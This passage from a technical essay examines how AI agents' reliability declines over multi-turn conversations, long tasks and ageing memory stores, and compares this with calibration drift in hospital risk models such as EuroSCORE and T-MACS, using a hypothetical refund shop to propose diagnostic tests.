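In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or querying a database, and had a simulated user reveal each one piece by piece. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the complete instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so splitting and rewording the instructions did little harm by itself.

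The researchers ran every conversation ten times. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) grew by 112%. The models could usually still do the task, but they were much less reliable. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, guessed the missing details and then relied on their own wrong answers. The two reasoning models they tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, which is another reason to be cautious about the immunity Sinha and colleagues found.

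Repeating the full instruction at the end of the conversation only partly fixed the problem. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 out of 100 when the user revealed the instruction piece by piece, and 76.6 when a final message repeated all the pieces. It scored 90.9 when given the same list of pieces with no earlier conversation. Since the final message already contained all the information, the remaining gap of about 14 points must come from the earlier conversation.

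*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes models getting lost in long exchanges to a breakdown in communication between the user and the model. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the model's own earlier replies. The researchers replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged, but replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged". The final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.027 over 2,973 conversations with five models, the newest of which were GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In a smaller set of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the short placeholder and 0.068 when the placeholder was repeated to match the length of the original replies, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the text.

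For these five models, revealing the instruction in pieces lowered the score by about 0.19 on average, so deleting their earlier replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss. The effect of deletion varied widely. It raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that involved choosing function calls, but lowered them by 0.133 on coding tasks and by 0.149 for DeepSeek V3.2 across all tasks. Deletion removed useful work as well as mistakes, so its small average effect doesn't show that mistakes are harmless.

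### Small errors over many steps

Compounding needs no such feedback. Suppose a task has H steps that must all be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability r, whatever happened before. It gets two steps right with probability r × r, three with probability r × r × r, and all of them with probability

success = r^H

At r = 0.99, the agent completes about 90% of 10-step tasks, 80% of 22-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. If a typical request grew from 10 steps to 22, that alone would produce the refund shop's fall from 90% to 80%. The formula can also be turned around to give the length of task that the agent completes with probability s:

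H = ln(s) / ln(r)

For a task success rate of s = 0.5, an agent with a per-step accuracy of r = 0.99 can handle tasks of about 69 steps, and one with r = 0.995 can handle about 138. Halving the per-step error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can handle.

H should count the steps a task requires, which may be far fewer than the steps an agent takes. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, define a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it. An agent that takes 50 actions to make a purchase that requires eight is doing a short task badly. They lengthened tasks in a controlled way and collected more than 3,100 runs of agents based on GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. Success fell as tasks got longer, and planning and memory problems became the dominant causes of failure. If every kind of error had a constant chance per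 step, longer tasks would fail more often but for the same mix of reasons. Compounding therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the failures, although a language model assigned the failure labels and the researchers compared them with experts' labels on only 40 runs.

The formula also assumes that one error ruins the task. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs of agents that used computers and websites, including agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The agents recovered without help from 725 of the 1,403 errors identified (52%), often within a few steps. If an agent repairs half of its errors, a per-step accuracy of 0.99 has roughly the effect of 0.995, so r^H calculated with the raw accuracy underestimates the chance of success.

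Whether r stays constant is harder to establish. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord argued that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. He withdrew this claim in 2026 after further analysis, concluding that "their hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on". A hazard rate is the chance of failing at a given point after getting that far. A declining rate would be hard to reconcile with agents copying their own errors.

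But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data behind this conclusion can't support it, because they pool easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 20% chance. The average chance of failure at the first step is 10.5%. After ten steps, most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average has fallen to 3%, even though the chance of failure per step hasn't changed for any task.

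Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's error rate rises during a task. If the rate is constant, the agent is as likely to succeed twice at a task of length H as to succeed once at a similar task of length 2H, because r^H × r^H = r^(2H). This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks. If agents do worse on the longer tasks than this predicts, their error rate is probably rising during the task. Zhao applied this test to repeated runs published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. For five leading models in one release of the data, the results suggested a rising rate. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human task times. The test also assumes that long tasks are no harder per step than short ones, and METR's data aren't enough to confirm that.

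### Step count or context length

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, makes the boldest claims for compounding. The study covers 10,664 runs of nine models, all small or well behind today's best, such as Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. In three of the four task families, the agent receives a series of instructions to update account balances, keep track of a variable or edit a string. In the fourth, it follows a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each step. Mittal reports that r^H fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

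Being the best of three simple curves doesn't make r constant. Under r^H, doubling the number of steps should square the success rate, which is easy to check for the tool-calling task:

| Model | Success at 4 steps | Success at 8 steps | Success at 16 steps | Expected at 16 steps (8-step rate squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
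| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o-mini fits the rule between 8 and 16 steps but drops sharply between 4 and 8. The larger models do well at first, then drop faster than the rule allows. One smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, improved from 0.07 at 4 steps to 0.33 at 16. All the rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably rests on about 15 runs and has a wide margin of error. Still, the overall pattern looks more like an agent hitting a limit than one with a steady error rate.

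Mittal also finds that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This drop contradicts a constant r but is not clear evidence of copying. In the string-editing task, one wrong edit makes every later version of the string wrong, even if the agent makes the remaining edits correctly. Unless the scoring gives credit for a correct operation on an incorrect string, as Sinha and colleagues' did for totals, accuracy will fall simply because errors carry forward.

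The projections to other benchmarks have a more basic problem. Mittal gives a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and says that the geometric law then predicts 42% success on tasks of 8 steps and 24% on tasks of 100. But 0.61^8 is about 0.02, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. Mittal most likely calculated r^H separately for each combination of model and task and then averaged the results, although the paper doesn't say so. Averaging last can give a much higher figure. For example, two agents with r = 1.00 and r = 0.22 have an average r of 0.61, but their average success over 8 steps is 50%, because one always succeeds and the other almost never does. If so, the 24% figure would mean that about a quarter of the combinations were nearly perfect, probably on the easiest tasks, and that almost all the others failed, so it wouldn't describe a typical agent on a 100-step task.

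Mittal's other main claim is that the number of steps causes the decline and the length of the context does not. The evidence comes from giving agents the same operations in three ways, on the three instruction-following families only:

- In the natural version, the agent received one instruction per turn and kept the whole history.
- In the compressed version, it had the same number of turns but saw only a summary of the current state and the most recent part of the history.
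- In the padded version, it received all the instructions in a single message. Despite the name, this version did not add filler.

Success declined fastest in the compressed version, where each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69, compared with 0.44 in the natural version and 0.40 in the padded one. Mittal concludes that a long context can't be the problem, since shortening it made the decline faster. But compression also removes information, including, as Mittal acknowledges elsewhere, the agent's own earlier reasoning. The shorter context could have helped while the missing information did more harm. To isolate length, the experiment would need another version with the same steps and the same information plus irrelevant text.

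Sinha and colleagues got the opposite result when they let a model see only its most recent turns. Accuracy improved as the model saw fewer turns, because the task required only the latest total and the next number. Whether trimming helps or hurts seems to depend on whether the agent still needs the discarded text. Mittal's warning against careless trimming is still sound, even though the experiment can't rule out an effect of length.

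### The history-swap test

The effect of a flawed history varies so much between models and tasks that the refund shop has to measure it on its own agent. It could run replays similar to those by Li, Li and colleagues, who replaced good and bad replies alike, but it should replace only the mistakes.

A shop can test whether its agent's earlier errors cause later ones. It takes a recorded run in which the agent handled several orders and made some errors, and cuts the recording off at step 60. An employee then corrects each error in a second copy, keeping the number of tokens the same and adjusting the tool results to fit. Both copies end with the same new request. The shop runs the next step about 100 times from each copy and compares the error rates. If the agent makes more errors after the flawed history, its earlier errors are the cause, because the instructions, request and length are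 identical.

For a fair comparison, the new request should concern a different order from those with errors. If the agent recorded a wrong price at step 40 and needs that price at step 61, it will get the answer wrong even if it isn't imitating its earlier errors. The order database must also be in the same state for both copies, or the agent may have to work with the results of earlier errors, as the trading agents did with their portfolios. The edited steps must keep the labels that show whether text came from the agent, a user or a tool. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models rarely corrected a false claim in their own earlier reasoning, but did so much more often when the same words appeared as a message from a user or a tool.

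The shop should choose the step in advance instead of picking one where the agent failed, because a failure that was partly bad luck will often disappear on any rerun. Chance matters even at temperature 0. When Li, Li and colleagues ran 60 of their strongest single-reply edits three times each, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time. Testing versions with a quarter or half of the errors left in also helps, because the error rate should rise with the number of errors if copying is the cause.

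The swap shows whether mistakes can cause further mistakes, but not how much this matters in everyday runs. To measure that, the shop can run a set of tasks with known answers many times and plot the error rate at each step, judging each step by the information the agent had at the time. It should plot runs with and without an earlier error separately, and compare runs of the same task, because hard tasks produce both early and late errors. At each step, it should count only the runs still in progress.

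| Measurement | Length or fading instructions | Copying earlier errors | Compounding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step, runs with no earlier error | Rises with depth | Level | Level |
| Next step after flawed history, compared with clean history of equal length | Same | More errors | Same |
| Success on whole tasks as they get longer | Falls | Falls | Falls |

A dashboard usually shows the bottom row, which isn't enough to tell the three apart. More than one may also be true of the same agent, as with the smaller models that Sinha and colleagues tested.

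If the agent copies its errors, the shop can correct them in the history, or remove them and keep a short note of what went wrong. Shortening everything the agent wrote earlier is riskier, because a refund agent's later steps usually depend on its earlier ones. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that replacing all of a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often did not lower quality and used about an eighth of the context, but they studied ordinary chats, in which 36% of the user's messages made sense without anything that came before. If errors only compound, editing the history will do little, and the shop would do better to check important steps before the agent goes on, or to redesign the task so that it needs fewer of them.

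## How memory kept between sessions degrades

Starting a new run clears an agent's context, including any earlier mistakes it might copy, but not its memory store. If the refund agent once saved a false note that the shop refunds shipping costs, it can repeat that mistake in new runs for months.

### Why stored notes tie behaviour to the calendar

The simplest arrangement, which Anthropic offers to developers, is a directory of text files. The agent checks the directory before it starts a task and saves what it learns as it works, so it can read those notes in later conversations. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also keeps notes, but it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them into each session, according to *How Claude remembers your project*. Other systems search their saved entries and pass a few matches to the model.

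*Your Agents Are Aging Too* writes the process as

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; θ)

Here M_t is the store at session t, H_t is that session's conversation, and U is the procedure that updates the store. θ represents the procedure's settings, such as which model writes the notes and how long they may be. Because the context includes part of M_t, the same message sent in March and in June gives the model different inputs, so it may answer differently even though its weights haven't changed.

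Most of the change in an agent's stored memory depends on how many sessions have passed, so the memory of a frequently used agent changes faster. But some of it depends on elapsed time. GitHub automatically deletes any fact that its coding assistant, Copilot, has stored but not used for 28 days, so the assistant may behave differently after a month without use.

### One budget, from note to answer

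Suppose the shop's agent also helps customers choose products. In March a customer, Ana, says she can spend $800 on a bicycle. In May she raises this to $1,000, and in July she asks which bicycle to buy. To answer well, the agent must have written down the new figure and kept it, and must now find and use it.

The model has to choose what to save before Ana asks her later questions. It may write "Ana is looking for a bicycle" and leave out the amount. Even a complete note can lose the amount, because many systems rewrite old notes to save space, and each rewrite may drop it.

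By July the store may also hold her brother's bicycle budget and her own budget for a helmet. A typical search turns the question and each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the few notes whose numbers are closest to the question's. If the search returns ten notes and the store now has fifteen about budgets, the search can miss the right one even though that note hasn't changed.

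The old $800 note is a separate problem. It is as relevant to Ana's question in July as it was in March, so a search based on relevance may keep returning it, as *PACMI* (2026) points out. Some changes are only implied. If Ana mentions in June that she has lost her job, her budget has probably changed, but she hasn't given a new one. The *STALE* (2026) benchmark tests whether agents notice such changes.

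Finally, the model has to act on what it reads. In the hardest tests of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one memory system retrieved the latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

Even strong models have trouble with changed facts. Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, asked GPT-5.4 about facts that had changed over a long series of conversations. It answered 92% of the questions correctly with the full history in its context, but only 77% when it had to rely on its own size-limited notes. The model could evidently understand the changes, so the drop in accuracy came from its note-keeping.

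### Four kinds of ageing

AgingBench, the benchmark in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, measures four kinds of decline separately:

- Compression is the share of facts that are no longer in the memory at the end.
- Interference is the drop in accuracy on facts that are still there, as similar entries accumulate.
- Revision is the share of changed values for which the agent gives a version other than the current one.
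- Maintenance is the extra share of facts lost after an event such as replacing the model that writes the memory.

The researchers generated conversations for six kinds of assistant, which help with research papers, a user's budgets and diet, a project team's decisions, a software codebase, a personal notebook, and a mixture of travel, shopping and email. They inserted facts and changes to facts into ordinary conversations, along with lookalike facts, such as the library card numbers of both the user and an uncle. The main timelines run for 50 sessions (about 122,000 tokens), and a second set runs for 200. The user states all the lasting facts in the first eight sessions. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the agent answers questions and a program compares its answers with the correct ones.

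They tested ten memory systems and six models in more than 400 runs. The table shows five of the systems, each averaged over 18 timelines. In each cell, the first percentage is for GPT-4o-mini and the second is for the much newer GPT-6 Luna. In systems where a model writes the memory, the same model also answers the questions.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
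|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval (every exchange stored word for word) | 0 / 0 | 37 / 37 | 57 / 54 | 0 / 0 |
| Mem0 (a model extracts facts, then searches them) | 10 / 8 | 29 / 18 | 87 / 35 | −1 / 1 |
| Notebook that the model edits | 76 / 9 | 17 / 3 | 50 / 6 | −21 / 18 |
| Summary rewritten after every session | 88 / 56 | 15 / 21 | 56 / 13 | −3 / 24 |
| Latest session plus a summary of the rest | 88 / 97 | 16 / 17 | 19 / 4 | 7 / −1 |

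Plain retrieval keeps every stored fact, but GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions about those facts fell from 95% to 58% as similar entries accumulated. The model rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. The prompt encouraged this by limiting answers to a name or number, but a shop could easily miss such errors because the replies look normal.

The summaries lost most of the facts, partly because the researchers limited them to 2% of the length of the history. In one timeline, the user mentions a favourite cosmetics brand once, in session 4. GPT-6 Luna kept the brand in its summary until session 30, but by then the entry had moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the growing text. When later versions exceeded the limit, the harness cut text from the end, including the brand. A harness that cut elsewhere might have lost other facts instead. In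 the same timeline, GPT-4o-mini recorded the brand in its notebook as a shop and started answering with a neighbour's favourite brand. It later deleted 86 notes in a single update, leaving five.

The interference and revision columns are easy to misread. The interference figures for the summaries cover only the facts that survived, which with GPT-4o-mini is about one of the eight tested per timeline, so they don't show that summaries protect a fact from confusion. The revision figures come from values that changed 24 times in 50 sessions, far more often than most customers change a budget. In the 200-session timelines, GPT-6 Luna with plain retrieval gave the current value 97% of the time when the value had had six versions, but only 32% of the time when it had had 30. Ana's single change would therefore probably cause much less trouble than the table suggests.

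Questions about the history of a value are harder. With the entire record in its context, GPT-6 Luna correctly counted the versions of a value in 92% of cases when there were six and in 6% when there were 30. An agent that needs such a count should keep it in a database field and update it with each change.

### What a stronger model repairs

A better model helps only with the stages it performs. The accuracy figures for facts at session 50 show this clearly:

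| What the model reads | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 8% | 94% | 97% |
| Plain retrieval | 58% | 62% | 69% |
| Notebook that it edits itself | 19% | 87% | 92% |
| Latest session plus a summary | 7% | 2% | 8% |

With plain retrieval, the model chooses the search terms and reads the results, but a fixed index determines which exchanges it sees. Even a better model can't use an exchange that the search never returns. With the notebook, the same model writes, rewrites and reads the notes, so a better model's gains at each stage add up. Unlike the summaries, the notebook had no set word limit, which may account for part of its advantage.

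To measure maintenance, the researchers replaced the memory-writing model at session 30, kept the answering model, and compared the result with a run without the replacement. A notebook started by GPT-4o-mini kept 21 percentage points more of its facts when GPT-6 Luna took over, while one started by GPT-6 Luna lost 18 points more when GPT-4o-mini took over. These effects varied widely between timelines. Newer models don't always do better. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a latest-session-plus-summary memory from Haiku 4.5, the memory lost 64 points more of its facts. Such a loss can occur when a shop upgrades its model or when a provider changes the model behind an unchanged name.

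Changing the model that reads existing notes can also affect performance. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested two small open models on 48 synthetic histories. Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.3 points lower with notes written by Llama-3.1-8B than with its own, while Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes. The quality of the notes mattered more than whether the reader had written them. In a preliminary check, Llama's notes kept 64.5% of the necessary evidence and Qwen's kept 85.6%.

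No attempt to repair poor notes succeeded without the original conversations. Goyal and Ray counted a repair as successful if the new model reached 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. With the conversations available, Qwen succeeded for 34 of the 48 histories, but Llama succeeded for none because it reached its output limit before finishing. A shop that keeps only notes therefore cannot recover what they left out, although keeping customers' full conversations creates privacy obligations.

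### Finding the stage that fails

AgingBench also includes a method for finding out whether a wrong answer comes from writing, reading or use. The agent answers the same questions under three conditions:

1. Baseline: the agent uses its own notes and its own search.
2. Perfect retrieval: whatever the agent searches for, the search tool returns every stored note that contains the right value or one of its competitors.
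3. Perfect context: the agent receives the original lines of conversation that state those values, so its notes and its search no longer matter.

The second and third conditions don't indicate which value is correct, so the model still has to choose. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies under the three conditions, then

reading error = A₂ − A₁
writing error = A₃ − A₂
use error = 1 − A₃

The three errors add up to 1 − A₁, the agent's total error rate. Here are two agents with invented accuracies:

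| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 60% |
| Perfect retrieval | 90% | 65% |
| Perfect context | 95% | 95% |
| Reading error | 30 points | 5 points |
| Writing error | 5 points | 30 points |
| Use error | 5 points | 5 points |

Agents C and D give Ana the wrong price range equally often. Agent C usually has her new budget in its notes but doesn't find it, so a better search could help a lot. Agent D usually hasn't written the budget down, so a better search would rarely help. If the harness puts the whole memory into the prompt, there is no search to replace, so the researchers instead check whether the right value appears in the memory text. They count a missing value as a writing error and an overlooked one as a reading error.

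In one of their cases, a user asks which bank works with their budgeting app. Six of seven systems named the bank that works with another person's app. Three of the six answered correctly when given perfect retrieval, and the other three only when given the original conversation. Plain retrieval had found both banks, but not the lines that showed whose app was whose. Mem0 had stored the wrong bank in a note that began "It integrates with", without recording what "it" was.

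Goyal and Ray used a similar method and found a similar pattern. About 80% of the errors with model-written notes came from writing the notes, while 81% of the errors with plain retrieval came from the search.

In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute many more failures to how the model uses evidence. They report that evidence was available but unused about ten times as often as it was missing (220 against 21 of 300 test questions). But they counted evidence as available if a separate, simple search found the session that contained it, so the model that answered may never have seen the relevant lines. When they gave it the evidence directly, it answered between 80% and 84% of the failed questions correctly. By AgingBench's definitions, most of those failures would be reading or writing errors.

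*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) gives stronger evidence of failures in using retrieved memories. With three memory systems, 61–62% of the errors came after the system itself had retrieved the necessary memory. Some of its tasks include evidence that conflicts with a memory, which makes the choice harder than in AgingBench.

Clutter, meaning irrelevant text in what the agent retrieves, may explain part of the disagreement. With Mem0 at session 50, GPT-6 Luna made use errors on 2% of AgingBench's questions when it received only the relevant lines. When the researchers mixed those lines into the text the agent had actually retrieved, the figure rose to 20%. The perfect-context condition removes clutter as well as bad notes, so it underestimates use errors and can make the writing stage look worse than it is. The researchers therefore use the profile to decide which stage to examine first, not as an exact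 breakdown of causes. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) divides use errors further by supplying first the right passage and then the plain fact, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". An agent that fails with the passage but succeeds with the fact didn't understand the passage, while one that fails with both didn't apply what it knew.

AgingBench's numbers also depend on its artificial setting. The conversations are generated, and the researchers haven't yet checked whether deployed agents show the same pattern. Most questions ask directly for a value, such as the name of the user's nutritionist. When the researchers instead asked for an email to "my current nutritionist", so that the agent had to realize it needed the name, accuracy was lower from the earliest sessions. Real agents mostly receive indirect requests like this, so their memory may be less reliable than the benchmark results suggest.

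### The store-restore test

A memory store can become worse than no memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 repeatedly turn correct solutions to visual puzzles into general lessons. On 33 puzzles, chosen because the model had solved them at least sometimes without memory, its average accuracy was 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten. Choosing the puzzles this way inflates the no-memory figure, but it doesn't explain the fall between the first round and the tenth.

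In another experiment, agents managed their own memory over 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 28% without memory, peaked at 40% with it, and ended at 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory, peaked at 58%, and ended at 48%, still above its score without memory. Measuring from the highest score exaggerates any later decline, but DeepSeek also ended below its score without memory.

The refund shop can look for such damage by running the same tasks with three stores: the current one, an empty one, and one restored from an earlier date. As with the depth probe, it should run them on the same day and in random order, so that only the memory differs. The agent should work on read-only copies so that the test doesn't add notes. These success rates are invented:

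| Current store | Store from March | Empty store | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 90% | 70% | The store has degraded since March but still helps |
| 78% | 90% | 85% | The store has degraded and now does harm |
| 78% | 78% | 70% | The store hasn't degraded, so any decline since March has another cause |
| 78% | 78% | 85% | The store was already harmful in March |

The tasks used to compare the current store with the March one should depend on facts that were recorded by March and are still true. Otherwise the March store will fail only because it lacks newer information, such as Ana's $1,000. To test facts that have changed, the shop can compare the current store with a copy from which an employee has removed the outdated figures.

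Comparing the agent with one that has an empty store is fair only on tasks that the agent can do without memory. Comparing the answers one by one helps, because an average can hide the fact that memory helped some customers and harmed others. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) does this by sorting questions according to whether memory improved the answer, worsened it or made no difference.

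The shop needs to prepare for the test before anything goes wrong. The hosted memory stores described in Anthropic's *Using agent memory* save a version after every change, but Anthropic may delete past versions after 30 days. No single command restores a store, so the shop would have to write the old contents back into a copy. Regular exports avoid both problems. If the system uses search, the shop should also rebuild the whole index with one embedding model (the model that turns text into numbers). Goyal and Ray found that re-indexing everything with a newer embedding model raised accuracy by 11.9 points, while re-indexing only half raised it by 5.0, and the system gave no error message.

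A short test can reveal only large declines. When Goyal and Ray used 20 questions to predict accuracy on 140 others, the prediction was off by about 10 points on average.

If the March store does better, the shop can test exports from April and May to find when the decline began. A sudden drop between two dates suggests a bad update, like the one that deleted 86 notes, and the shop can look for it in the edit history. A gradual decline fits crowding or repeated rewriting. The perfect-retrieval condition can help tell those two causes apart, because it restores accuracy only if the right notes are still in the store.

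## How hospital risk models with fixed coefficients became less accurate

If the refund agent does as badly with its March notes as with its current ones, its memory isn't the cause. The customers, the shop's records or the right answers may have changed instead. Language model agents are too new for anyone to have followed such changes over a decade, but hospitals have long used risk models with fixed coefficients and recorded what happened to the patients.

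### Calibration and discrimination

A hospital risk model turns facts about a patient into the probability of an event, such as death after an operation. Emergency departments in Greater Manchester use one called T-MACS for patients with chest pain. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, give its formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.713 ECG + 0.847 angina + 0.607 arm + 1.417 vomiting + 2.058 sweating + 1.208 hypotension + 0.089 troponin − 4.766

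Here p is the probability of an acute coronary syndrome, such as a heart attack. Troponin is the blood level of a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Each other term is 1 if the patient has that sign and 0 otherwise. A patient with a troponin level of 5 and no other signs has a p of 1.3%, below the 2% limit for "very low risk", so doctors can consider sending the patient home. If the patient is also sweating, p rises to 9.4%.

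The coefficients correspond to an agent's frozen weights. Suppose the laboratory switches to a test that reads 10 units higher on the same blood. The first patient's p becomes 3.1%, and the doctors keep this healthy person in hospital, although neither the patient nor the formula has changed.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the events occur. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who will have the event above those who will not. The usual measure of discrimination is the c-statistic, also called the AUROC. It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counting as half (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024, *Perioperative risk scores*). A model that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

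In this invented example, a fixed model sorts 1,000 patients into two risk groups:

| | Predicted risk | Deaths at launch | Deaths after care improves | Deaths if the groups no longer differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 low-risk patients | 5% | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| 200 high-risk patients | 30% | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Observed deaths ÷ predicted deaths | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| c-statistic | | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

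When better care halves every patient's risk, the model predicts twice as many deaths as occur but ranks patients by risk almost as well as before. In the last column, the predicted number of deaths is correct, but the ranking is useless for identifying which patients are at higher risk.

Poor calibration matters whenever staff use a risk threshold to make decisions. Suppose the hospital gives a preventive drug to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%. After care improves, the true risk in the high-risk group is 15%, so 200 patients get a drug that the hospital's rule no longer justifies, and this problem is almost undetectable from the c-statistic.

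### Riskier patients and safer operations

EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) summarizes its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the rate predicted by the model rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Observed deaths therefore fell from 73% of the predicted number to 37%. The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

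The predictions rose because patients were older on average, more of them had recently had a heart attack, and fewer were having only a bypass operation. Surgeons may have become more willing to operate on such patients because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. This shift in patients changed P(x), the distribution of inputs, and by itself should have raised the death rate too. If deaths had kept their original ratio to the predictions, the death rate at the end of the period would have been about 5.6%. The actual rate was half that, so the risk of death at a given score had roughly halved, which is a change in P(y | x).

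This calculation assumes that the recorded risk factors meant the same thing in 2011 as in 2001, but they may not have. Van Calster and colleagues note that using a model can improve how staff measure its inputs, and some patients may have looked sicker only because staff recorded more about them.

*Cardiac surgery in older patients* covers a national series of operations from 2002 to 2016. Among patients aged 80 or over, the average death rate predicted by EuroSCORE rose slightly, from 14.2% to 15.0%, while the actual death rate fell from 8.9% to 4.4%. A change in the patients' recorded risk can't explain that fall, because the predictions didn't fall. Better care is the likelier reason, although surgeons may also have chosen patients who were healthier in ways the model doesn't measure.

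In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) fitted seven models of several kinds to 2003 admissions at US veterans' hospitals, to predict which patients would suffer a sudden loss of kidney function during their stay. They then checked each model's predictions over the next nine years. Discrimination stayed steady for all seven, with c-statistics of roughly 0.75, but all of them overestimated the risk. The rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over those years, even though patients were getting older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer.

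If the event rate falls because a hospital admits healthier patients, a good model predicts fewer events and can stay accurate. The model increasingly overestimates risk when the rate falls among patients with the same model inputs. This seems to have happened in the veterans' hospitals, as it did in heart surgery.

Drift affected the seven models unequally. Overestimation grew year by year in the regression models, which use formulas like the one for T-MACS, but stayed small and stable in the random forest (an average over many decision trees) and the neural network. Since all the models were applied to the same patients, the difference must come from the models themselves. The age of the method doesn't fully explain it, however. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) also examined predictions of death within 30 days of admission, and in that study a regression that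 penalized large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest. Two frozen models can therefore respond quite differently to the same change, so one agent's record shouldn't be assumed to predict another's.

### New codes and new laboratory tests

The models for heart surgery and the veterans' hospitals kept ranking patients well. But a change in the records can ruin the ranking too, and much faster.

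Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, studied 21,877 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital that replaced its record software in 2008. The new software stored every measurement under a different code. Heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045, so a model trained on the old codes received no heart rate data for patients after the switch. The c-statistic fell by as much as 0.29 from the first test year for a random forest that predicted death, and by 0.10 for one that predicted a long stay.

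These models lost accuracy even though the researchers retrained them every year on all earlier records. When the new codes arrived, those records contained no examples of them, and most of the models recovered slowly afterwards. Grouping the 181 raw codes into 68 clinical concepts helped, because both heart-rate codes then fed the same input, and the largest drops shrank to 0.06 and 0.03. Clinical experts had to build these groups by hand for this one database.

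Ordinary testing would have hidden much of the problem. When Nestor and colleagues shuffled all the years together before splitting the data, as most researchers did with these records, the random forest scored 0.82. It averaged 0.76 when they tested it only on years after its training data.

A new laboratory test is harder to notice, because its results are recorded under the same name. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organization, that predicts hospital admissions from 48 inputs. After March 2023, laboratories used a new kit to measure one of these inputs, an enzyme called LDH, and its values gradually shifted. Clalit's retrospective simulation compared predictions with and without a correction for the kit. After 18 months, the shift had a negligible effect on most patients' predicted risk, but it moved the prediction by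 more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and by more than one point for about 1%. The Boston models lost every measurement at once, whereas this model's other 47 inputs kept their meaning.

Changes in coding can also alter the outcome that researchers use to judge a model. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) notes that a new coding standard, such as the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10, two editions of the international list of diagnosis codes, can change a model's inputs and the definition of its outcome at the same time. A hospital can cause a similar shift by looking more carefully for a condition. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that recorded delirium became more common at a German heart hospital while its staff were making a major effort to recognize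 it. A model that was right about the old rate would seem to underestimate the risk, much as a refund agent's score changes when the shop hires a stricter grader.

### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

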